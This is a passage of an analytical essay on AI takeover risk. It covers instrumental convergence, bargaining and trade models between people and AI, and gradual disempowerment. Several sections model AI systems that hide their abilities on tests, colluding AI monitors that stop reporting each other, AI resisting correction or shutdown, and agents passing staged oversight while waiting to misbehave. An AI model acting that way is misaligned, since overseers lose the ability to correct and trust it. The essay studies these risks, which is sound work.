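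Thorstad would find money useful for many things but wouldn't rob a bank, even if certain to get away with it, because other things matter too, such as fairness and the welfare of others. Most people pursue some power, few seriously harm others to get it, and hardly any try to rule the world. An AI with several values might behave similarly.

Thorstad argues that a misaligned AI need not be dangerous, because misalignment can be slight. A dangerous AI must either care far too little about disempowering people or care so much about something else that it would disempower them anyway. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines the second kind, an AI that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a model that was already far from the best, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is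 decent evidence that language models don't read instructions as crudely as Russell's AI does, but poor evidence about their goals, since a model that was only pretending to be good would give the same answer.

Thorstad also criticises the mathematical case for instrumental convergence. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a large class of simplified decision problems, most possible sets of rewards make it best for an agent to keep its options open. An agent that is shut down can only stay shut down, so most sets of rewards favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues measured "most" by shuffling the rewards among the possible outcomes and counting how many arrangements favour each choice.

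Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. Because Dreamland contains so many options, the theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there. If real AI systems would go there too, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But if they would see that Dreamland is no better than shutdown, counting options doesn't predict what they will do.

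We can't infer which rewards training is likely to produce from how many are possible. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap those numbers, we get a person who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean an ordinary upbringing could easily have produced such a person.

This is a serious problem for Saklakov's general claim that almost any misaligned AI would seek confrontation, because the claim relies on Turner's theorem. The formula for when confrontation benefits the AI doesn't need the theorem, but it describes an AI that cares only about its own reward and has no objection to harming people. Thorstad questions whether training would produce such an AI.

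Carlsmith gives the strongest reply, accepting that the argument from instrumental convergence is much less clear when takeover is difficult. But if an AI could take over very easily, it would only need to see some advantage in being in charge compared with its best alternative, even if it had no passion for power. Scruples like Thorstad's about robbing banks might not stop it either, because it could have a great many routes to power and its scruples might not rule out all of them.

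The reply is good, but it is about strong AI systems. Thorstad's objection still mostly holds for a weak AI, which has few routes to power, a high risk of failure and perhaps a tolerable alternative. An AI could therefore have a decisive reason to cooperate this year and lose that reason later, even if its goals don't change. Carlsmith thinks people should try to avoid giving any single AI that much of an advantage, and that they may well succeed. In the meantime, they can shape what the AI wants and limit what it can do.

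An AI could also gain great power without setting out to rule the world. Carlsmith notes that AI systems might begin by seeking a little more freedom, a few more resources or slightly better odds of survival, as ambitious people often do, and aim at takeover only near the end. Thorstad's contrast between wanting a salary and wanting world domination is less reassuring if the first can lead to the second. But an AI that begins this way has to make its first gains while it is weak, when the risk of losing everything gives it the most reason not to try.

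AI researchers are divided on how likely power-seeking is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of them saw at least a 50% chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Thorstad argues against a claim about a wide range of agents, but a takeover might need only one. If 95 models out of 100 had the scruples of an ordinary person, the other five would still have to choose between acting and waiting, and one of them might be the model most of the world used.

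## Whether trade and law would hold as AI grows stronger

A weak AI may cooperate because it has little chance of winning a fight. That reason fades as the AI grows stronger. Trade might then keep the peace by giving each side a reason to want the other around, and law might do so by penalizing cheating. If trade and law held, an AI could become rich and influential without much danger to people, and it would matter less whether anybody noticed its first small gains.

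### The case for lawful gain

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) expects AI systems with their own long-term goals to arrive well before any of them could overpower humanity. Their owners could retrain or delete them at any time, so some would try to escape and others would ask for more freedom. Barnett suggests that people seriously consider granting them some freedom while keeping other controls in place.

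An AI that aims to get paperclips has to deceive its owners if the law forbids it to own property. If the law lets it sell its labour and buy paperclips, and it has only roughly human ability, it has little reason to steal them, because people may catch it and switch it off. An AI that valued theft for its own sake would still steal, but Barnett thinks few AIs would have such goals.

This reasoning works best if AI gains power gradually. A system that went from helpless to invincible almost overnight would skip the period in which it could both profit from a deal and lose by breaking one. If progress is smooth, that period could last a long time, and many competing AI systems would each hold property that the others might want to take. A system that expects newer models to overtake it also has some reason to support a general rule against robbing the weak, much as working people support pensions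 they hope to draw later.

In the long run, human labour would lose its value and people would be less able to retaliate. Barnett replies that an AI would have less reason to harm people, because they would also be less of an obstacle to it, just as hunter-gatherers are little obstacle to most people today.

A commenter on the post objects that the AI will want to exceed whatever limits people set. The AI gets more paperclips with property than without it, but it might get still more by also secretly releasing a pandemic. It might accept a 40% risk of getting caught if it could double its wealth. People could pay it not to release the pandemic, but that is extortion, and the AI could repeat the demand five minutes later. People have to accept worse deals as they become less able to resist.

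Barnett answers that in the near future an AI would have too much to fear from retaliation. This seems right for a weak AI. He also argues that AI would create so much wealth that even extortion wouldn't leave people worse off than if AI had never existed. This claim is much stronger, and it could be false even if nobody starts a war.

### Rights to own, trade and sue

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) turns the idea into a legal proposal. An AI is currently its developer's property. A developer whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the government will back the developer if the AI resists. As in Saklakov's model, each side has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein think this is probably a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better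 off at peace.

Threatening to punish the AI adds little, since it already expects people to switch it off. Giving it a right not to be switched off doesn't help much either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AI improved, and the right benefits the AI roughly as much as it harms people.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights that companies already have to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. A contract not to destroy the other side would be worthless, because the destroyed side could not sue to enforce it. But people and AI systems could make billions of small bargains, such as trading computing time for a cancer cure, and each would make both sides richer. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could start to deter it.

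Suppose one side would gain 60 by attacking and keep 50 by staying at peace, so it attacks. If trade also earns it 1 a year during peace, and it values each year's income at 95% of the previous year's, all its future trade is worth 20. Peace is then worth 70, which is better than attacking, provided it expects the other side to keep the peace too. If trade earns only 0.4 a year, peace is worth 58 and attacking is again the better choice.

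The proposal is meant for AI systems of moderate power. Salib and Goldstein consider today's systems too weak to need it, because people can still control them reliably. A system at the other extreme might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein expect the range in between to be wide because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at everything may prefer to hire them for simple work and spend its time on something more valuable.

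The proposal reduces an AI's motive to gain power secretly by giving it a lawful way to gain power openly, which complicates the early-weakness argument. People could then correct an AI only when it broke the law, so it could accumulate wealth for years without anyone having the right to stop it. Salib and Goldstein think the incentives for peace outweigh this danger. Some US states have moved in the opposite direction by passing laws against AI personhood.

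### Trade against force

Countries sometimes get what they want from one another by war and sometimes by trade. Bales points out that trade can be the better choice for purely selfish reasons, since war harms even the winner and neither side can be sure of winning. Trade may also make a rival less dangerous, because the rival would lose income by fighting.

Research that Bales cites suggests that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but trade with many partners can make war more likely because no single partner is essential. If the same is true of AI, trade would best prevent conflict in a world with only one advanced AI, but people would have no other AI systems to help them against it. In a world with many advanced AIs, people could find allies more easily, but each AI could more easily do without trading with them.

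If AI improves fairly continuously, some systems should pass through Bales's Goldilocks zone, where an AI can dominate people and still gains from doing so. But perhaps any AI that could dominate people would already be too capable to need their labour or be threatened by their anger. The zone is more likely to exist if AI's abilities are uneven, for example if a system can take over computer networks but still needs people for physical work.

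Even inside the zone, an AI might prefer trade because people could still hurt it. Beyond the zone, it might lose interest in controlling people and leave them alone, but it would also have one less reason not to harm them.

People can lose their independence through peaceful trade. Critics accuse both the US-backed Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative of using economic ties to gain power over weaker countries. An AI could do the same without using force.

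### Promises that a stronger side can break

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model associated with political scientist James Fearon. In the model, two sides are dividing resources, and a war would destroy part of them, so there should always be a peaceful division that both prefer to war. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources. By fighting, it can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the original total, while people can expect 56%. Any peaceful division that gives the AI between 24% and 44% is better for both.

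AI and people may still fight if they disagree about who would win. If the AI thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and people think it has only 10%, the AI will demand at least 48% and people at least 72%, which together is more than there is to divide. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI. Its abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and people who see AI as a docile tool may think they are certain to win.

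War can also break out when both sides know the odds. Fearon and Robert Powell argued that a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms, so the declining side may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

For example, suppose the AI's chance of winning a war will rise from 30% to 90%, fighting destroys 20% of what is at stake, and the later period will last ten times as long as the present one. In the later period, the AI could expect to get 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% by fighting, so people can expect at most 28% from a peaceful deal. Even if the AI let them have everything in the present period, they would get only 1 + 10 × 0.28 = 3.8 in total. If they fight now, and the winner keeps what is left for both periods, they can expect 11 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 6.2.

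A binding promise would solve the problem. If the AI could commit to taking 34% throughout, people would get 7.3, and the AI would get 3.7 instead of the 2.6 it could expect from war. But nobody may be able to enforce that promise once the AI is stronger.

The "war" in this example could simply mean that people switch the AI off while they still can. Countries have acted on similar reasoning, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

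Some bargains are especially hard to strike because they would change the balance of power. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would have a decisive military advantage. Goldstein thinks people and AI would have the same problem in bargaining over an off switch or an AI's right to improve itself. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI, while even limited self-improvement would strengthen it.

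Fearon also argued that two sides may be able to keep bargaining if power shifts continuously, which supports Barnett's hopes for gradual progress. Goldstein therefore recommends limiting how fast AI improves, measuring its abilities better and increasing trade. But even if bargaining keeps the peace, the terms can get worse for people. In the example above, their share would fall from at least 56% to at most 28% without a war.

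### What trade alone can secure

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether a peaceful bargain would leave people better off than they were before AI. In his model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share *x*, their welfare is

1 − e^(−*sx*),

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI triples their productivity, so that *s* = 3, they need only one third of the resources to be as well off as before.

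The AI's independence, θ (theta), is the fraction of its maximum output that it could still produce without human support, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If the AI takes everything, it loses that support and gets θ times its maximum output. If it leaves humans a share *x* large enough to keep their support, it gets (1 − *x*) times its maximum output.

An AI that doesn't care about humans will therefore give them less than 1 − θ. They need more than one third to be better off than before AI, so trade alone can achieve this only if

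θ < 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

This assumes that the AI can maintain the human support it needs by leaving people a third of the resources or less.

| AI's independence (θ) | Upper limit on humans' share | Human welfare at that limit, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 144% |
| 50% | 50% | 123% |
| 67% | 33% | 100% |
| 80% | 20% | 71% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The limit depends on how well the AI could manage without people, not on how capable it is. Competition between AI systems for human partners can raise the human share to the limit but no further. Comparative advantage doesn't remove the limit either. It implies only that people still contribute something, so θ is below 1, but here θ has to be below two thirds.

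Higher human productivity helps. If *s* were 10, people would need only a tenth of the resources, and trade could keep them better off than before AI until θ reached 90%.

An AI with strong bargaining power would offer much less than the limit. Suppose that humans would lose half of their pre-AI welfare if negotiations failed. In the extreme case, even an AI that depended on humans completely could then get them to accept about 13% of the resources, which would leave them half as well off as before AI. Barnett's claim that people wouldn't end up worse off than without AI therefore fails if the AI can make refusing its terms harmful enough. In an example from Mohseni where AI's bargaining power grows with its independence, trade stops keeping people above their old standard of living when θ is only about 34%.

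### Human leverage

Human leverage is what people can withhold from an AI or do to it if cooperation breaks down. The AI's dependence on people is one source of leverage. The damage they could do to it is another. If γ (gamma) is that damage as a fraction of the AI's maximum output, people can be better off than before AI only if

1/3 < 1 − θ + γ.

For trade and law to hold, an AI that is 80% independent would have to expect people to destroy more than 13% of its output otherwise, and a fully independent one more than a third. A reliable off switch would be more than enough. But if the AI's output grew tenfold and people could still do only the same damage, the share they could destroy would fall from, for example, 50% to 5%.

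Also, only people who control something the AI can't get elsewhere have this leverage. If several groups can supply the same thing, the AI can play them off against one another. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing. This group stays better off than before AI until θ passes 92%, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. Everyone else already needs the AI to care about them a good deal when θ is 50%, because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict.

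### When a stronger AI would still spare people

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic, even about an AI that is far stronger than people and cares nothing for them. In his example, the AI wants zinc that people own. If people can credibly threaten to punish theft, it buys the zinc instead of stealing it.

A threat to punish an AI for theft is credible only if punishing it costs people less than the theft does. This is a problem for the early-weakness argument, since people might not spend $5 million tracking down an AI that had stolen $1 million of computing time. But they might do it anyway, to discourage later thefts or because they feared what the AI would do next.

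Thompson then supposes that people can't punish the AI but can move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI. An AI that took everything would drive them away, so a patient one takes less. Even if they have nowhere to go, a patient AI may tax them instead of robbing them, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. Taxing is at least as good for the AI as robbing if

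δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) ÷ (*S* − *s*),

where *S* is what it gets by taking everything in the first year, *s* is what it can take each year after that (not the productivity in Mohseni's model), *T* is the yearly tax, and δ (delta) is how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. If it could take 100 units of zinc now and 10 a year afterwards, or collect a tax of 40 every year, it would choose the tax as long as δ was at least 67%.

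In the hardest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, so there is little to steal, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. A patient enough AI accepts this offer. The worst outcome therefore requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape. Thompson warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term could backfire, though this matters mainly once an AI is too strong for people to punish.

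Mohseni sets a higher standard than Thompson. An AI that taxed people heavily forever would spare them in Thompson's sense, but they might still be much worse off than before AI.

Thompson's main cases also assume that the AI wants what people produce. When θ is 1, there is no tax income to protect, and a patient AI might prefer to use the land for something else. Thompson replies that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that people could pay it to limit side effects such as pollution. But people could pay it only if they had something it wanted.

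### Stopping while the terms are good

If people expect the terms to get worse, they may want to halt AI development while they still can. In Mohseni's two-period model, they halt if the later agreement would give them less than the present one. Some of these halts are wasteful, because both sides could have done better under a later agreement if the AI had been able to commit to it.

Mohseni gives an example in which AI becomes 50 times as capable between the two periods. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, wasteful halts occur in 65% of the later situations he examines. If the AI gives human welfare 80% of the weight in its decisions and its own goal 20%, the figure rises to 86%, because people have a better deal to protect. The wasteful halts disappear only when the weight on human welfare reaches about 99.5%.

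A binding commitment could also prevent them, but it would have to restrain an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced it. Mohseni therefore recommends making such commitments before people lose the ability to halt.

People also need to know when to halt an AI. If they stop every AI they know to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests. Suppose it values continuing at 10 and testers have a 50% chance of detecting the deception. It will then hide its abilities if the loss from doing so is less than 5. In the model, this holds for both aligned and misaligned systems, as long as highly capable systems are rare enough that people let apparently weak ones continue.

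A low test score would then be poor evidence that an AI was weak, and catching an AI hiding its abilities would be poor evidence that it was misaligned. Researchers have already gotten language models to underperform deliberately. Hidden abilities are a problem for anyone relying on the early-weakness argument, because tests are one of the main ways to find out whether an AI is still weak.

### When misaligned systems spread

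Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, and the ones that keep more resources may spread faster. Mohseni supposes that an aligned system leaves a share of its resources to humans, while a misaligned one keeps everything unless monitors catch it. If the aligned system leaves one third, it keeps 67%. If monitors catch 90% of misaligned systems and take half the resources of each one they catch, misaligned systems keep an average of 55%, so they die out.

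Now suppose that the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population and that the misaligned ones don't report each other. As misaligned systems spread, monitors catch fewer of them. The tipping point is at a misaligned share of

1 − (1/3 ÷ 0.45) = 26%.

The misaligned systems die out below 26% and take over above it. At 30%, for instance, monitors catch 63% of them, so they keep 68.5% of their resources on average, slightly more than the aligned systems do.

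The tipping point is very sensitive to how good the monitors are. If they initially caught only 70% of misaligned systems, the tipping point would fall to about 5%. At 60%, misaligned systems would spread however rare they were at first. If monitors took all the resources of the systems they caught, instead of half, the original tipping point would rise from 26% to 63%. Using monitors from outside the AI population would remove the tipping point, as long as they kept catching 90% of misaligned systems.

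The model assumes that AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep. That seems plausible for systems that own property or run on stolen computing time. It is less true of today's commercial systems, whose developers decide how many copies to run, though customers might prefer a misaligned system if it seemed more useful.

### Whether AI goals are insatiable

If an AI doesn't need people and they can't hurt it, their welfare depends on what it wants. Mohseni calculates how much weight such an AI must give to human welfare for people to be better off than before AI. With *s* = 3 and an AI that has all the bargaining power, the weight has to be more than

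κ ÷ (κ + 1.1),

where κ (kappa) is how much the AI can achieve towards its own goal with each unit of resources. This gives about 48% when κ is 1, 90% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100. The exact percentages depend on the units that measure the two kinds of benefit, but the required weight gets closer and closer to 100% as κ grows.

This result assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that as it becomes more capable, extra resources become more valuable to it compared with what people would get from them. Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, and Thorstad points out that most people want some power but not unlimited power, which also counts against the assumption. Economic growth could weaken it too. If κ and *s* were equal and grew together, the required weight would stay at about 73%.

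Mohseni tested the assumption that the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability, using 16,384 combinations of parameter settings for the model. Under this assumption, 42% of the combinations required a weight between 90% and 99.99%, while none required as much as 90% without it. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities, but they show that the need for near-perfect alignment depends almost entirely on this assumption.

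Even in the second version, the AI gains something from every extra unit of resources. But an AI that could get everything it wanted from 60% of the world's resources would lose nothing by leaving people the third they need, and would do so if it cared about them even slightly. The limit of two thirds on θ wouldn't apply to such an AI. Mohseni replies that people will always need some land, food and energy, and that an AI with an open-ended goal could find a use for all of them. That is true but doesn't show that AI systems will have open-ended goals.

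Barnett argues that keeping people comfortable would take few of an AI's resources, which is convincing for an AI with limited goals. Mohseni accepts this for people who care only about consumption, but many also want to be able to correct the AI, and even an AI with modest goals has a reason to resist that. The more effective human oversight is, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it. Suppose people give 20% of the weight to control and 80% to consumption, and the AI, which again has all the bargaining power, would otherwise fully achieve its goal. If people with full control had a 10% chance of correcting the AI, it would have to give human welfare a weight of at least 33% to accept their control. If they had a 50% chance, the weight would have to be at least 71%.

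## How much power people hand over willingly

In Mohseni's model, trade protects people less as AI comes to need them less. People may make AI systems independent by putting them in charge of one job after another, so the systems wouldn't have to steal anything. Early weakness doesn't prevent this, because an owner can ask an AI to run a warehouse that it could never seize.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of society by willingly handing over power to AI, even if no AI schemes to gain it and every system does what its users ask.

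### Why economies, states and cultures have served people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people may get more of their influence from being needed, since institutions can't function without them and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could manage without people.

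Wages have made up about 60% of US economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and can afford it because an employer wants the customer's work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to other tasks. If AI can do the other tasks too, most people lose their wages, and businesses have less reason to make what those people want.

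Power can shift to AI without any company intending it, because a company that has people check every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so fewer can do those jobs later. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while automation is partial, then collapse before it is complete. A few years of rising pay would therefore be poor evidence that workers were keeping their position.

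States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. By one account, governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. Automated forces might also carry out orders that soldiers and police officers would refuse.

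The argument about culture is similar but more speculative. Beliefs that ruined the people who held them have usually died out with their communities. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, a harmful belief could spread without healthy human believers. The main early example is Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote so much about Sydney that their accounts entered the training data of later models, some of which now imitate it with little prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the actual harm was small.

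They also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could be hard to notice. Suppose that 1% of an economy serves the purposes of AI systems and grows by 30% a year, while the rest serves people and grows by 3%. After about 20 years, the two parts are equal in size and people are about 80% richer.

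### How one loss leads to another

If people lost their economic power, they might hope to regain some of it through politics. Replacing their wages through taxes would seem to take only a small share of output. Suppose wages are 60 out of a total output of 100, and AI then raises output to 1,000 and cuts wages to zero. A tax of 6% of output would replace all the lost wages.

Kulveit and colleagues object that this only shifts the burden to the state. People who once funded the government through taxes would depend on its payments just as it stopped needing their work, which would give it more power over them and weaken their influence on it. Companies could also use their growing profits to shape policy and public opinion in favour of more automation, much as the tobacco industry spent decades influencing politicians and consumers. Giving governments more power to protect people from manipulative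 AI content would let governments decide what citizens hear.

This is all plausible, but the argument is qualitative, so it's hard to tell how strong the links are. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can outlast the dependence that helped produce them, at least for several decades and while the state still needs people to staff it.

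According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), delegating work to AI becomes an existential danger when people permanently lose the means to revise what they have delegated. By that standard, a government that used AI for most of its paperwork but could return to human officials within a year would have lost little. A government that used AI for half as much but had nobody left who understood the work might have lost more.

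### AI in charge before anything goes wrong

*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk Christiano gave some years ago, describes what he then considered the most likely route to catastrophe. In this scenario, AI systems already design and run factories, warehouses and data centres before anything bad happens. They write most code, make most trades, run most investment firms and handle complicated lawsuits, and they would fight a war if one broke out. People who still work in these fields rely on AI to tell them what is going on.

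In such a world, people can no longer follow how the systems reach their decisions, so they train the systems based on results. Events also move too fast for human inspectors, so people rely on AI to monitor other AI, which makes correction, in Carlsmith's sense, depend on the systems that might need correcting.

Christiano thought people would probably have been fine if every deep learning system had turned against them at the time of the talk. In his scenario, that stops being true because people deploy AI more and more widely.

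Christiano expects AI systems to reach a position where they could take over together even if things go well. In the good futures, people don't let this happen until they have good reason to think the systems wouldn't try. The result is therefore catastrophic only if a large share of the systems are misaligned and fail at about the same time. Christiano thinks this could happen if they were trained in the same way, for example if training rewarded them for high scores and they could secure those scores by seizing control.

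Christiano's recent warning is much more urgent. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), a transcript of lectures he gave in November 2026, he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. After such a takeover, even a president who wanted to stop the AI systems would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes the actual probability is much lower because he doesn't expect them to go that fast.

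Christiano says he has no quantitative model behind these judgements. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). "High risk" may therefore mean a probability below 50%, although he has become more worried since. In two months, his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating rose from 50% to about two thirds.

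The warning is not a prediction that gradual disempowerment will be complete by 2029. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) writes that his main worry for the very short term is the process of AI development itself. A few companies could lose control of the systems that do their research while most of the world's factories and courts still run much as they do today. This would still involve a willing handover, since the companies chose to automate their research, but only a few people would have made that choice.

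Competition makes it harder for people to refuse to hand power to AI. Christiano told his audience that not using AI is risky when other companies and countries are using it (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). A general who thinks automated weapons have a 10% chance of turning on their owners may still want them if the enemy has them.

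Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a slow handover would be safer than a fast one. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book, they say they can predict where AI development will end up but not how it will get there. AI might become dangerous in six months, or progress might stall for many years, but either way they expect AI to keep improving long after people can no longer keep up, and to gain more and more power. In their view, the point of no return comes when any group of AI systems could take the planet's resources for itself. After that, people do well only if something in the group cares deeply about them.

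Christiano would agree that AI systems will probably reach that position. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether people can use the time before then to make sure the systems wouldn't want to take over. A slow handover gives people more time to test systems, repair them and change the law. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that extra time doesn't guarantee success, but they say little in their answer about why people would waste it.

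### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A small handover that began in October 2026 shows how people might use the time. Utah normally requires a licensed professional to prescribe medicine, but it has waived this rule for an app from Nolla Health. The app examines photographs of a patient's face, chooses from eight topical acne treatments and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes an AI prescribing app that physicians supervise less as it treats more patients. Physicians approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go to the pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks a sample of at least 10% once a month.

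The company can advance to the next step only if the app's prescriptions match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and the app misses no "hard stops", meaning patients who shouldn't get the drug (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). Companies in the programme also have to report how often physicians disagree with the AI compared with how often they disagree with one another (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Regulatory Relief Process*). This requirement is sensible because 95% agreement would be excellent if two dermatologists agreed only 90% of the time, but mediocre if they agreed 99% of the time.

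These stages test whether the app can do this job for these patients. They are good at catching a bad system but less good at catching a slightly unsafe one. Suppose one patient in ten is a hard stop, so the first stage includes 10 hard stops and the second includes 40. An app that misses 20% of hard stops has about an 11% chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second. One that misses 2% has about a 36% chance of passing both. That risk may be acceptable for creams whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but it wouldn't be for a drug that could kill a patient who shouldn't take it.

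The stages can't show how a system would behave if it knew nobody was checking. An acne app has no reason to behave differently when unchecked, but a general-purpose agent that was waiting for a better chance to misbehave would also pass every stage. Continued random checks help, as long as the AI can't tell which cases physicians will review. Even then, a single bad prescription after the 500th patient could have a 90% chance of escaping review.

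The stages also don't measure what many such handovers would do together. Health officials want AI partly because they are short of staff. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. If AI fills the gap, hospitals have less reason to train replacements, which could lead to the loss of human skill that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Every pilot could pass its tests while the state slowly lost the doctors it would need to undo the handovers.

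For now, Utah can easily reverse course, because the pilot ends after a year unless the state renews it, for up to two more years. But the company already hopes to expand and is exploring birth control prescriptions, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warned of "scope creep" in an earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. She argued that once people have accepted a tool, its maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

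The results of the earlier pilot are mixed but reassuring overall. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that over five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other cases. The AI passed 28% of all cases to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in about a third of them. This error rate gives the state a reason to keep physicians involved, though that reason would weaken if the rate fell, and the state might then remove them.

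### Small matters before large ones

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes an influential case against sudden catastrophe. A central part of this case is that a system has to prove reliable in small matters before anyone trusts it with large ones. On this view, an AI that misread its instructions badly enough to endanger the world would already have failed at much simpler jobs.

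Driverless taxis are a good example. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) describes how Waymo spent more than a decade developing its cars before it opened a fully driverless service. It began with safety drivers on the sunny, regular streets of suburban Phoenix. By June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had on the same roads.

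Skorburg thinks today's AI agents are far more capable than reliable, and that this gap protects people from a sudden takeover for now. But the gap won't last forever, and most ways of closing it involve rebuilding human work around AI, which worries Skorburg more than an AI rebellion does.

If people give more power to AI systems that prove reliable, reliable systems will end up with a great deal of it. This is the main limit of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument as a reply to gradual disempowerment. Choosing systems for their reliability makes a crude or erratic AI less likely to get an important job, but Kulveit and colleagues describe what happens when AI does its jobs well.

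The filter also depends on people using it. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026) that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to what could go wrong while developers were still building and testing a model. A hospital can wait for evidence that a system is reliable, but a developer has to run the system to get that evidence. They think they were right that problems would show up early, while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The public has reacted fiercely to fairly small harms, though Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether this will change how companies behave.

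### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, bases a critique of gradual scenarios on that kind of reaction. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss worse, but Jedlička argues that they leave out feedback that would slow the process down. The societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real ones are full of conflict. Using a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička says that an invention opens a door, and people still decide whether to go through it.

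People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who expected AI to take their jobs might strike or demand bans years before it could do the work. Jedlička calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity", and thinks it might disrupt society before advanced AI does.

This is a strong objection to any claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. The state laws against AI personhood are an early sign that people do push back. But pushing back may change the terms of a handover without stopping it. Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, protesting that nobody had consulted the board about it. The state refused but dropped two drugs from the list. Nolla then met the board before starting its own pilot, and a physician chosen by the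 board oversees the prescription reviews.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect the pressures in the economy, politics and culture to undermine it. Who is right probably depends on when people resist. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so it would have much less effect once AI could replace them. People are therefore in the best position to resist early on, when they have little to complain about and their wages may even be rising.

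### Handing power to AI or to its owners

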